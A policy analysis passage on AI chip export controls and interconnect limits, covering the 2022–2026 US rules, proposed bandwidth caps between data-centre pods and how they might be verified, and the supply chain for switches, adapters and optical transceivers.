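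Theoretical calculations suggest that a limit on link speed could slow inference far more than it slows training. Zhao and colleagues calculated the fastest rate at which DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if each device held one expert and communication were the only bottleneck. With 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, the two exchanges at each layer take 121 microseconds, which limits the model to 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB/s each way that NVIDIA's newer 72-GPU racks provide, the exchanges take under 7 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

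### Why DeepSeek-V3 doesn't measure the cost of the limit

DeepSeek's success shows that a capable developer could train a strong model on H800s, but nobody trained the same model on H100s for comparison, so we can't tell how much the slower links hindered training. Most of the design choices also had other purposes. Sending tokens to only a few experts reduces arithmetic, 8-bit numbers save time and memory, and DualPipe hides InfiniBand traffic that an H100 cluster would also have had. DeepSeek might have adopted all of these even with faster links.

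The $5.6 million is also a poor guide. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, where much of the cost of working around slow links would appear. A company with weaker engineers might have paid more, or given up without publishing anything.

DeepSeek-V3's training run was also small by frontier standards. It used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/150 of the estimate for Grok 4, and ran on an eighth as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama. We therefore can't tell from this run whether slower links hurt larger clusters more.

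### The 2023 replacement

The government didn't wait for DeepSeek's results before changing the rule. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had learned of additional chips that could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it had restricted. It removed the link-speed condition from 3A090 with effect from 17 November. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this was the condition around which NVIDIA had designed its chips for China. (In its replies to public comments, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the transfer rate as a parameter, but the new thresholds do not include one.)

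The new entry used two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is almost the same as the 2022 processing score, with a more exact definition. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now fell under the strictest controls if it had

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

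A second tier covered data-centre chips with somewhat lower figures. Exporters could send these chips to China only after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for a possible objection. The tier's minimum density was 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, and 1.6 for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400.

The density measure addressed a gap in the link condition. Under the 2022 rule, a chip with a TPP of 4,700 needed no licence for China even if its links were extremely fast, so a buyer could have combined many such chips into a powerful cluster. Lowering the TPP threshold alone would have caught older chips and gaming cards that the government didn't want to restrict. Density separates modern, efficient chips from older ones. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the aim was to prevent workarounds that "take certain chips and string them together". The government was thus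 still worried about connected chips, but it now regulated each chip's computing performance relative to its area instead of its link speed.

A manufacturer could stay below the density thresholds only by spreading the same processing power over more silicon, which raises the cost. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needed at least 750 square millimetres of silicon, close to the largest single die that factories normally make. One with a TPP just under 4,800 needed about 3,000 square millimetres, or four such dies.

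The table applies both rules to NVIDIA's chips. The processing and link figures are based on NVIDIA's ratings. The densities are based on die areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 square millimetres for the other chips.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink bandwidth, both directions | Performance density | Covered by 3A090 in 2022 | Covered by 3A090 from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
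| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 | No | No |

Dropping link speed also removed the distinction that had exempted gaming cards. The bureau replaced it with a test of whether the manufacturer had "designed or marketed" a chip for data centres. Chips made for other uses now came under 3A090 only if their TPP reached 4,800, and even then exporters only had to notify the bureau. The RTX 4090 was in this notification-only group.

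The 2023 wording fits optical and analog processors less well than the original did. It covers chips with one or more "digital processing units", which seems to leave out a purely analog or photonic chip, although most published designs also contain digital circuits. The density measure also fits these processors poorly because, as CSET explains, it counts only the area of dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors, typically at 16 nanometres or below. A photonic die made on an older production line would add nothing to that area, so its density would have no meaningful value.

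### Link speed after 2023

NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds. Its TPP was just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2, so it needed no licence under 3A090. It had less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed. The rule no longer limited link speed, so NVIDIA gave the H20 the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth as the H100. It also had faster memory than the original H100. The fast links and memory made it well suited to running large models.

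The US restricted chip exports based on link speed again in April 2025, this time through a letter to one company. NVIDIA disclosed in a securities filing that the government now required licences to export to China the H20 and any other circuits achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Read literally, this covers a chip with 900 GB/s links even if its processor is slow. That would be stricter than the 2022 version of 3A090, which didn't cover chips on the basis of fast links alone. The filing gives no method for calculating a "combination" of the two bandwidths.

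The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in Chinese supercomputers. Since 2022 a separate rule had restricted chips for any supercomputer in China that exceeded a set speed within a set physical volume, so in principle the United States already had a limit on clusters. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a reprinted news report, quotes the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as writing that DeepSeek's cluster for V3 probably breached that rule. If so, the rule failed to stop a cluster that DeepSeek later described in public.

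The H20 requirement led NVIDIA to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments in the quarter the letter arrived, when H20 sales were $4.6 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). The government approved some H20 sales in August 2025, but they brought in only about $60 million.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, and introduced case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. One example in the rule is NVIDIA's H200, which has the same processing speed and 900 GB/s links as the H100. An exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, also may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.

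The 2026 rule sets no maximum for link speed. An applicant must declare each chip's interconnect bandwidth and explain any change in specifications since the chip's launch. An independent American laboratory must then test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the bandwidth is no higher than declared. These tests are more reliable than the manufacturer's brochure, which the 2022 rule had used. If the government wanted to limit link speed again, it would already have a definition and a testing procedure.

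The new definition also closes a possible loophole. The 2022 transfer rate excluded connections to volatile memory, so two processors could in principle have exchanged data through shared memory without that traffic counting. Under the 2026 rule, all bandwidth to the usual kind of working memory must count as either memory or interconnect bandwidth. Links between chips in the same package still do not count as interconnect bandwidth.

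Few chips had reached China under the new policy by mid-2026. The government licensed small numbers of H200s in February, and NVIDIA assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its outlook for the quarter that ended in July.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new licence requirements for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of total TPP. The rule also adds requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips sold there end up in China. None of the changes in the summary limits link speed. At the end of 2026, the general US rules restrict processing power, density and memory bandwidth but not link speed, which exporters report.

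### Did the idea fail, or only this version of it?

On one reading, the episode shows that limits on link speed don't work. NVIDIA had a compliant chip within weeks, DeepSeek adapted its software, and the government dropped the criterion after a year. Research on low-communication training supports this reading, since it suggests that developers can reduce their need for bandwidth much further than DeepSeek did.

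The speed of NVIDIA's response is weak evidence for it, however, because NVIDIA did the same when the rule changed. The H20 fitted the TPP and density thresholds as closely as the H800 had fitted the link threshold. But the loss to the buyer differed. To comply in 2022, NVIDIA cut the H100's NVLink bandwidth by just over half and left its speed in AI arithmetic unchanged. To comply in 2023, it cut that speed by 85%. Manufacturers will design chips to fit any published threshold, so a regulator has to consider how useful the best permitted chip will be.

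By that standard, the 2022 threshold was far too high to restrict training. It allowed 300 GB/s in each direction, whereas Meta's GPUs needed an average of only 1 to 3 GB/s each for gradients and 38 GB/s for tensor parallelism. The rule also restricted only chips that met both its link and processing conditions, so a chip below the link threshold could have unlimited processing power. The link condition therefore served more as an exemption from the processing limit than as a limit of its own.

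A much lower threshold might have had a large effect. Suppose each GPU could send and receive only 5 GB/s, which is 10 GB/s by the rule's two-way measure, or a sixtieth of the 2022 threshold. Llama's tensor-parallel exchanges would then take 47 seconds per step, so Meta would have had to abandon tensor parallelism. It could have placed one layer on each GPU and passed activations down a pipeline of 126 stages, which needs little bandwidth. But with Meta's 16 micro-batches, a simple schedule would leave the GPUs idle about 89% of the time. DiLoCo and similar methods wouldn't solve this, because they reduce communication between copies of the model, and the idle time arises within each copy. Dividing the batch more finely, or using chips with more memory, could reduce the idle time.

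A limit this low would also slow inference badly. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, cutting the link from 50 to 5 GB/s each way would lower DeepSeek-V3's maximum output speed from 67 tokens per second to about 7. A government might accept this if it wanted to restrict all use of large models, but not if it wanted to restrict only training. It is hard to slow training without slowing inference when a single limit applies to every connection of every chip.

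The rule also seems to have applied to the wrong unit. It measured each chip separately and put no limit on how many a buyer could connect. With one 400 Gb/s adapter per GPU, 128 H800s could together send 6,400 GB/s to the rest of a cluster, at least 16 times what a 128-GPU copy of Llama needed for its gradients. A limit on the group's external traffic could be hundreds of times lower than that and still leave the links inside the group at full speed for inference. Because the 2022 rule did not test such a limit, its failure is only weak evidence against limits on groups, though it is good evidence against generous limits on individual chips.

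## How could limits on links be built into data centres and checked?

The 2022 rule put no limit on groups of chips, but researchers have since worked out how such a limit might operate. All their designs divide a data centre into pods, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. They differ mainly in whether the boundary is enforced by the way the pod is manufactured, by the chips themselves or by the networking equipment around them.

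### Three ways to enforce a boundary

In a fixed set, accelerators can communicate at high speed only with a preset group of others. Kulp and co-authors introduced the idea in a 2024 RAND paper, and O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, describe how it might work. The chips would arrive as an integrated pod, and each would be permitted to connect only to the others in it. A root of trust, a small protected part of the hardware that verifies the rest, would secure this arrangement. The chips would shut down if they detected altered firmware or an extra device.

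Repairs are a problem for this design because a replacement chip is also a new device. In the simulation of Decoupled DiLoCo described earlier, each chip failed about once a year. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure roughly every three days, though not every failure requires a new part. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question.

An adjustable cap limits how many connections each chip accepts, instead of fixing in advance which chips form a pod. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change the limit. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes something similar for treaties, in which the parties would jointly agree on the rules and update them through a cryptographic procedure.

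A chip can count the devices it communicates with, but not all the devices in the cluster. Capping the first number would not by itself limit the size of a cluster, because copies of a model can average their gradients by passing them around a ring, in which each device communicates with only two others, however many there are. O'Gara and colleagues note that adapters and switches also have information only about the devices directly connected to them. They suggest that chips encrypt everything they send, so that a regulator can limit the size of the cluster by limiting who receives the keys. NVIDIA's H100 can already encrypt traffic on its connection to the host computer, but encrypting NVLink traffic would probably require similar hardware.

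Scher and Thiergart describe a limit that is built into the network and leaves the chips unchanged. A switch at the edge of each pod would allow either about 1 Mb/s or a normal speed such as 400 Gb/s, and an inspector could see which setting is in use. Inspectors would visit at random, and cameras would watch the equipment between visits. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for low-communication training.

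| | Fixed set | Adjustable cap | Networking equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with chips already in use | No, in its original form | Only if they have secure identities and link encryption, or someone adds a secure processor | Yes |
| Permanence | Lasts as long as the tamper protection | A regulator can change it remotely | The operator can undo it by changing the equipment, in view of inspectors |
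| What the inspector learns | Whether the pod is intact | Which chips connect to each other, and how many | The position of cables and switches |

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that the networking equipment could be ready in under two years, while adding a secure processor to existing servers would take one to three years and making new chips with stronger security would take two to five. If governments needed an agreement soon, only the design based on networking equipment looks realistic.

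It is also the easiest to abandon. A government that left a treaty could restore the fast links quickly, and Scher and Thiergart cite the American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran as an example of this kind of reversal. They doubt that limits built into chips would do much better over decades, because a determined state could eventually make its own chips.

All three designs have to protect every route out of a pod. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to carry averaged gradients between pods. Other proposed controls, such as licences for individual chips, would force a violator to compromise every device.

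### Metering traffic or reading it

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) distinguishes interconnect limits from network taps. A limit requires only a meter, whereas a tap copies the data itself. With that copy, the inspecting side can repeat a sample of the work on separate computers and check that the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs.

Taps can therefore reveal things that meters can't, such as which of two models a pod was running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) aims to use records of a cluster's traffic to prove that the operator ran no undeclared work. Deciding whether the declared work is allowed is a separate task.

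Taps also require much more equipment. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of a device that would sit behind a tap and reduce each packet to a short fingerprint, called a hash. A 400 Gb/s link can carry up to 595 million packets per second. A server with a 32-core processor could keep up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were very small. A more compact network processor reached only 162 Gb/s. Amodo Design notes that the server-based approach would need roughly one server per link. Each GPU in OpenAI's clusters has an 800 Gb/s connection, so tapping all of them this way would take a huge amount of equipment.

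Where a tap or meter is placed affects what it can detect. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that a tap on the network between machines captures traffic at its own level or on its way to a higher one, but can miss traffic that stays at lower levels. A meter has the same limitation, so neither device would detect training that stays within a pod.

Lucid Computing, which plans to build a limiter, concedes in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* that taps combined with repeated computation give stronger guarantees. But GPUs don't always produce exactly the same output twice, which makes it harder to compare the repeated computation with the original. The repeated computation also needs a place that both sides trust with the model and its users' data. Two rival governments might find it harder to agree on such a place than on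 a meter.

### How Scher and Thiergart reached 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart calculated an example cap from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B. They chose pods of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model for most of its training, because a pod that size can also run large models efficiently.

The cap has to be high enough for inference. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second, so 128 could read about 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The incoming text therefore needs

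40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85 KB/s.

Outgoing text needs only about 17 KB/s, because the model writes more slowly than it reads.

The cap also has to be low enough to obstruct training. Ordinary data parallelism needs 131 GB/s, about 1.5 million times as much as inference does. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a violator would use low-communication training, with exchanges a hundred times less frequent and a hundred times smaller. Each pod would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. To slow this about a hundredfold, they proposed a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction.

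The assumed ten-thousandfold saving was a rough guess in 2024, made by multiplying results from two separate methods, one of which researchers had tested only on fine-tuning. The guess has held up fairly well. Covenant-72B's settings reduce traffic about 2,200-fold compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step, within a factor of five of the assumption.

The hundredfold slowdown is less certain, because it assumes that pods exchange updates every 100 steps and wait for each exchange to finish. They could instead keep training while an update is in transit. Sending 8.12 GB at 125 KB/s takes 18 hours, in which a pod could complete about 10,500 steps. The cap would then reduce the model's quality more than the speed of training. Nobody knows by how much, since the DiLoCo experiments described earlier went only to 1,000 steps between exchanges. The loss of quality might be about as bad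 as a hundredfold slowdown, or much less bad.

Scher and Thiergart also considered a pipeline across 128 pods, for a model 128 times as deep as Llama. With 5,000 activations per token at 16 bits each, the cap would let through only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the developer compressed the activations a hundredfold. Even with unlimited bandwidth, such a large model would train at only about 21,000 tokens per second on the same 16,384 H100s, so the cap would slow it about 17-fold with compression and 1,700-fold without. Scher and Thiergart instead compare the 1,250 with Llama's training speed, which is about 2,000 times faster, and this exaggerates the effect of the cap. At 20 tokens per parameter, training this model on those GPUs would take over a thousand years even without a cap, so it is not a realistic threat on that hardware.

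A strict cap also makes it hard to start using a pod. Llama's parameters take up about 812 GB, so loading them at 125 KB/s would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart propose equipment that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. The transfer would take 16 seconds at 400 Gb/s.

This exception needs its own controls. If data could also leave during the fast period, pods could exchange complete, uncompressed updates every 48 hours. Loading a model requires only incoming traffic, so the switch could keep the outgoing limit in place. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending each model first to a server that the inspecting side trusts, which would check that the pod is allowed to receive it.

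### The 2026 prototypes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real hardware in a project that Scher supervised. They rented two servers with two A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A monitoring program on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds, and they averaged the readings over five minutes.

The training workloads were fine-tuning runs of Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model. The inference workloads were a 70-billion-parameter language model, an image generator and a video generator. Llama 3.1 8B was then trained again using DiLoCo, with updates exchanged every 500 steps.

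| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo | Almost none between exchanges, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Up to about 700 KB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s |

Video generation needed less communication than image generation, because each clip took so much computing that the servers had little data to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set an alert at 1 MB/s. Ordinary training and DiLoCo both triggered it, while all the inference workloads stayed below that speed once their models had loaded. They concluded that a hard limit at the same speed would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

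The gap between ordinary training and text inference is more than 200,000-fold, so measurement errors hardly matter for telling those two apart. The margin for images is much thinner. The test produced only one picture every two seconds, yet its traffic reached 70% of the threshold of 1 megabyte per second. A production pod with dozens of newer GPUs would make many more pictures per second and easily exceed that threshold. It would also exceed Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit per second, which is one-eighth as high.

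The DiLoCo experiment also did not compress updates the way the best current methods can, which weakens its result. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. If the run lasted about 80 minutes, the time needed to send 10 TB at 2 GB/s, its traffic averaged around 20 MB/s. Compression like Covenant-72B's could reduce that to about 0.3 MB/s, below the threshold. A frontier model would be easier to detect, since its updates would be at least a hundred times as large as those of an 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment shows that a meter can detect simple DiLoCo, but not what threshold would detect a better method on a large cluster.

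An operator could falsify the readings because the monitor was ordinary software running on machines the operator controls. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their version is not ready for production use and suggest that companies might first adopt such monitoring voluntarily to build confidence.

A second prototype moves the limit into separate hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo built a bandwidth limiter in 2026 using data processing units, programmable processors that handle a server's network traffic. The limiter works at the level of a tray, the removable unit that holds a few of a rack's accelerators. NVLink traffic between trays would bypass it, so in a modern rack the effective pod would be the whole rack. Judging by the two prototypes, slowing the links seems fairly easy. Choosing the right speed and making sure that no other route exists will probably be harder.

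### How quiet is inference?

The case for a cap depends on inference needing little traffic between pods. In the 2026 test, the language model fitted on one server, so the other server did not help compute its answers. The largest AI services sometimes use more than one server to compute an answer.

They also handle far more text than the 2024 calculation allowed for. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a current 72-GPU group running DeepSeek-R1 could process up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 MB/s for the whole group, eleven times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Lucid Computing's brief estimates similar text traffic but proposes a cap of 1 Gb/s per rack, a thousand times higher than theirs. This leaves room for prompts full of images, which could bring 30 to 60 MB/s into a rack, plus a further margin. The company generated the brief's underlying analysis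 with an AI model.

The last column of this table gives the time it would take to send the 8.12 GB update from Scher and Thiergart's example.

| Proposal | Pod | Estimated text traffic | Cap or threshold | Time to send one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 85 KB/s | 125 KB/s | 18 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 GPUs (estimate); 4 A100s (test) | 1.4 MB/s (estimate) | 1 MB/s (test) | 2.3 hours |
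| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with overheads | 125 MB/s | 65 seconds |

Low-communication training of a model like Llama would be practical under Lucid Computing's cap. A GB200 rack at the speed the company assumes would finish 100 of Llama's training steps in about 110 seconds, so a 65-second exchange could run in the background. Covenant-72B's settings require larger and more frequent exchanges, so with them the cap would slow training about threefold.

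Lucid Computing relies on two other obstacles to training. First, its pods have just enough memory to run a model of 6 trillion parameters, which it estimates is the size of current frontier models. Training a model ten times as large would take at least 16 racks, or 36 if the developer used only the GPUs' own memory, so the racks would have to exchange activations constantly over slow links. Second, a router sends each request to a random pod, which makes it hard to pass activations to the pod that holds the next stage of the model. The company estimates that such a run would need at least 350 times as many GPUs as it would without the limits, or take at least 350 times as long. It says that figure could fall to about 25 if operators could choose which pods each router serves.

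These obstacles protect only against training models larger than today's. If training takes 8 bytes per parameter, the figure Lucid Computing uses, the GPUs in one rack could hold a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters in their own memory, close to the size of GPT-4. The brief says that the router and cap would still prevent efficient training of smaller models across many pods, but the calculation for Llama suggests that the cap, at least, would not.

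Inference sends much more data between pods when one model spans several of them. In DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the smallest unit for generating text is 320 GPUs, with the model's experts spread across all of them. That is two and a half times the size of Scher and Thiergart's pod. Data for every token would have to cross the pod boundary at many layers, which a 1 Mb/s link could not support. The newest racks reduce this problem because they have enough memory for a model much larger than V3. The operator would still lose some efficiency by using smaller groups, and neither prototype measured how much.

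Cached data is another source of traffic. While a language model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For Llama 3.1 405B, this cache takes up about 516 KB per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens has a cache of 5.2 GB, although its text fits in about 21 KB. Some services, including DeepSeek's, read prompts on one group of GPUs and write answers on another, so the cache has to move between them. If one of Scher and Thiergart's pods did nothing but read prompts for Llama, it would send out about 21 GB/s of cached data, roughly a sixth of what ordinary training needs. (DeepSeek-V3's cache is about seven times smaller per token.)

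An operator could avoid this traffic by reading and writing in the same pod. If a conversation later moved to another pod, the new pod could recompute the cache from the text. Recomputing the cache for 10,000 tokens would take about a quarter of a second, whereas moving it at 1 Mb/s would take over 11 hours. Operators could therefore run inference under a strict cap, but only if they reorganised their services around it.

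Recomputing requires much more computation for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by repeatedly using tools such as web browsers. In Lucid Computing's design, every tool runs outside the pod, and each result comes back as a new request to a random pod, which must reread the whole conversation. If an agent used tools 100 times while its conversation grew steadily to 100,000 tokens, the pods would read about 5 million tokens in total instead of 100,000. Lucid Computing expects random routing to affect performance and says the effect needs more research. Demand for agents is growing, and AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) advertises a network processor specifically for speeding them up.

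### Training that stays within the limits

The text that pods generate during reinforcement learning would fit easily within a cap, but the pods also have to receive updated copies of the model. At 1 Mb/s, a model of a trillion parameters at 16-bit precision would take about six months to arrive, so the developer would depend on the fast periods for loading models. If inspectors approved each model before it entered a pod, they could block the intermediate versions, but they would need a way to recognise an approved model, which a meter alone can't provide.

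Some training methods, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leave a model's original parameters fixed and train a small set of additional ones. If these amounted to 0.1% of Llama's parameters, an update at 16-bit precision would be about 0.8 GB and would pass through a 1 Mb/s link in under two hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, and they warn that limits may not work against either. Scher and Thiergart raise a related concern that generating artificial training data could come to account for most of the computing used in training. That computing would be inference, which these limits deliberately allow.

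Limits on the links between pods don't affect training done entirely inside one pod. A pod of 128 H100s running at the speed Meta achieved could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, roughly 1/300 of the estimate for Grok 4's training. A regulator concerned only with the frontier might accept that. But 128 Rubins running at 35% of their rated 8-bit speed would need about eleven months to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training did.

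To keep a pod no more powerful than 128 H100s, a regulator would have to limit it to eight or nine Rubins. Together, those have about 2.5 TB of memory, too little to run a model with 6 trillion parameters even at 8 bits per parameter. As chips get faster, it therefore becomes harder to find a pod size that allows inference on the largest models but prevents substantial training.

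## Can switches, adapters and optical components be controlled separately from AI chips?

Networking equipment seems the quickest place to enforce a boundary between pods, because doing so would work with chips already in use. The equipment also has separate manufacturers and trade rules, so a government could try to restrict it without restricting AI chips. How well this worked would depend on how many networking parts a cluster needs, who makes them, and whether older or slower parts could replace them.

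### What the parts do

An accelerator sends data to another server through a network adapter, a card or chip that reads the data from the accelerator's memory and divides it into packets, each with a destination address. An optical transceiver, a plug-in module about the size of a finger, turns the adapter's electrical signal into light, and another at the far end of the fibre turns it back. A switch chip then reads each packet's address and sends the packet out through the right port. In some of Google's clusters, part of this equipment is replaced by an optical circuit switch, which redirects the light without reading the packets.

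Short links can use copper cable instead of transceivers. According to Patel and Nishball, copper works up to about 3 metres and the cheaper optical modules up to about 50 metres. Modules that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much as the cheaper ones, and those for longer distances more than ten times as much. A control on links between distant buildings would therefore apply to a smaller and more expensive class of module, although telephone and internet companies also buy these.

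### How many parts a cluster needs

Consider 131,072 GPUs with 800 Gb/s each, the most that the two-tier design of OpenAI and Microsoft can join. Each GPU has one adapter. For any half of the cluster to reach the other half at full speed, the first tier of switches needs as much capacity upward as downward, and the second tier must match it. The switches therefore need three times the GPUs' combined bandwidth:

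3 × 131,072 × 0.8 Tb/s ÷ 51.2 Tb/s per switch chip = 6,144 switch chips.

The cluster has two sets of links, one below the first tier and one above it, and each link has a transceiver at each end. If every link is optical, the cluster needs 4 × 131,072 = 524,288 transceivers of 800 Gb/s.

Slower switch chips have fewer ports, so the network may need a third tier of switches. The switches then need five times the GPUs' bandwidth instead of three times, and there are six transceivers per GPU instead of four. The last row of the table applies the same arithmetic to a 2024 design with double-port transceivers on the switches. Patel and Nishball point out that copper could replace the optics between GPUs and first-tier switches, which would lower that row's transceiver count to 196,608.

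| Cluster | Tiers | Adapters | Switch chips | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 GPUs at 800 Gb/s, 102.4 Tb/s switch chips | 2 | 131,072 | 3,072 | 524,288 |
| The same GPUs, 51.2 Tb/s switch chips | 2 | 131,072 | 6,144 | 524,288 |
| The same GPUs, 25.6 Tb/s switch chips | 3 | 131,072 | 20,480 | 786,432 |
| 98,304 H100s at 400 Gb/s, 51.2 Tb/s switch chips | 3 | 98,304 | 3,840 | 344,064 |

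These figures leave out the scale-up network. With nine NVLink switch trays for every 72 GPUs, the larger cluster would need another 16,384 trays. NVIDIA sells these trays as part of its racks, so a rule on accelerators would already affect them.

Switch chips would be the easiest parts for a regulator to register and track, since a cluster has only one for every 20 to 40 GPUs. Transceivers would be harder because they are small, numerous and often need replacing. If each link between a GPU and a switch fails about once in five years, as Patel and Nishball assume in their example, a cluster with 98,304 such links would have 54 failures a day. Some need only a restart, but technicians would still handle modules constantly, which would make it hard to seal the network. Because failed transceivers have to be replaced, an embargo on them would gradually degrade existing clusters as well as delay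 new ones.

### Who makes them

Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand* (2026), and NVIDIA and Celestica together had nearly half of those Ethernet sales. In early 2026, Celestica narrowly led NVIDIA, followed by Arista and then Cisco, which gained the most share according to Dell'Oro Group. NVIDIA also dominates InfiniBand because it bought the networking company Mellanox.

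These shares are for complete switches, and fewer companies design the chips inside them. Celestica is a contract manufacturer that builds switches around Broadcom's chips, and Arista also relies heavily on them. IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom’s Open Ethernet Fabric* puts the capacity of Broadcom's newest switch chip, Tomahawk 6, at 102.4 Tb/s and says rival chips have caught up on bandwidth. The main rivals are NVIDIA and Cisco. A similar group makes the fastest adapters, with 800 Gb/s models from NVIDIA and Broadcom and competing products from AMD.

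Chinese companies make their own slower versions. Centec, a Chinese chip designer, has developed a 25.6 Tb/s switch chip, which has a quarter of Tomahawk 6's capacity. Huawei designs its own switches and adapters. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, from 2025, connects 384 of its Ascend processors with an estimated 6,912 optical modules, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. That is 18 modules per processor, compared with four in the two-tier design above, partly because Huawei uses optical scale-up links where NVIDIA uses copper. Huawei can use so many because China is better at making optical modules than switches or adapters.

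Several figures for China's share of the transceiver market are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| What the figure measures | Chinese companies' share |
|---|---|
| Shipments of all optical transceivers, 2025 | About two-thirds |
| Revenue from transceivers for data communication, 2025 | About 60% |
| Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | About 56% |
| Shipments of modules of 800 Gb/s and above | Over 70% |

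The first two figures come from Counterpoint Research, as reported in the Korean news article *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026). The third is an estimate by TrendForce, another market research firm, republished by I-Connect007. The headline of *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) describes the 56% as a global market share, but TrendForce was estimating the capacity to build modules. Three exporters, Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, together have 46% of world capacity. The last figure is from Wallstreetcn's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, which puts Innolight's share of data-centre transceivers at about 27%.

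China's lead is in assembling, packaging and testing the modules. The American companies Marvell and Broadcom supply many of the signal-processing chips, and Kwon reports that Chinese manufacturers still depend on foreign suppliers for some advanced optical parts. The lasers need indium phosphide, a semiconductor material that has required a Chinese export licence since 2025. China and the United States could therefore each hold up the other's production.

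### How much would a buyer lose without them?

Switch chips are the strongest candidate for a chokepoint, because few companies design fast ones and the newest need advanced chip factories. But a buyer without the newest chips could still build a large cluster. By the table's figures, a buyer limited to 25.6 Tb/s chips would need almost seven times as many switch chips as a Tomahawk 6 user, and 50% more transceivers. This would add cost, power use and delay, but it would not cap the number of accelerators.

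Losing access to NVIDIA's networking would also create engineering work. Patel and Nishball explain that NVIDIA tunes its communication software for its own networks, so customers who choose Broadcom's chips must adapt it themselves. They expected every large cloud company to do so, because anyone with $4 billion for a cluster can afford the engineers.

Adapters are harder to separate from AI chips, since a chip designer can build network ports directly into an accelerator, as Intel did with its Gaudi processors. Transceivers are essential to a large cluster, but many companies make them, and a Broadcom-based switch accepts transceivers from any of them. NVIDIA's Ethernet switches may not work with transceivers that NVIDIA hasn't validated. A regulator could in principle use the same kind of check to make switches reject unregistered transceivers, if the switch maker cooperated.

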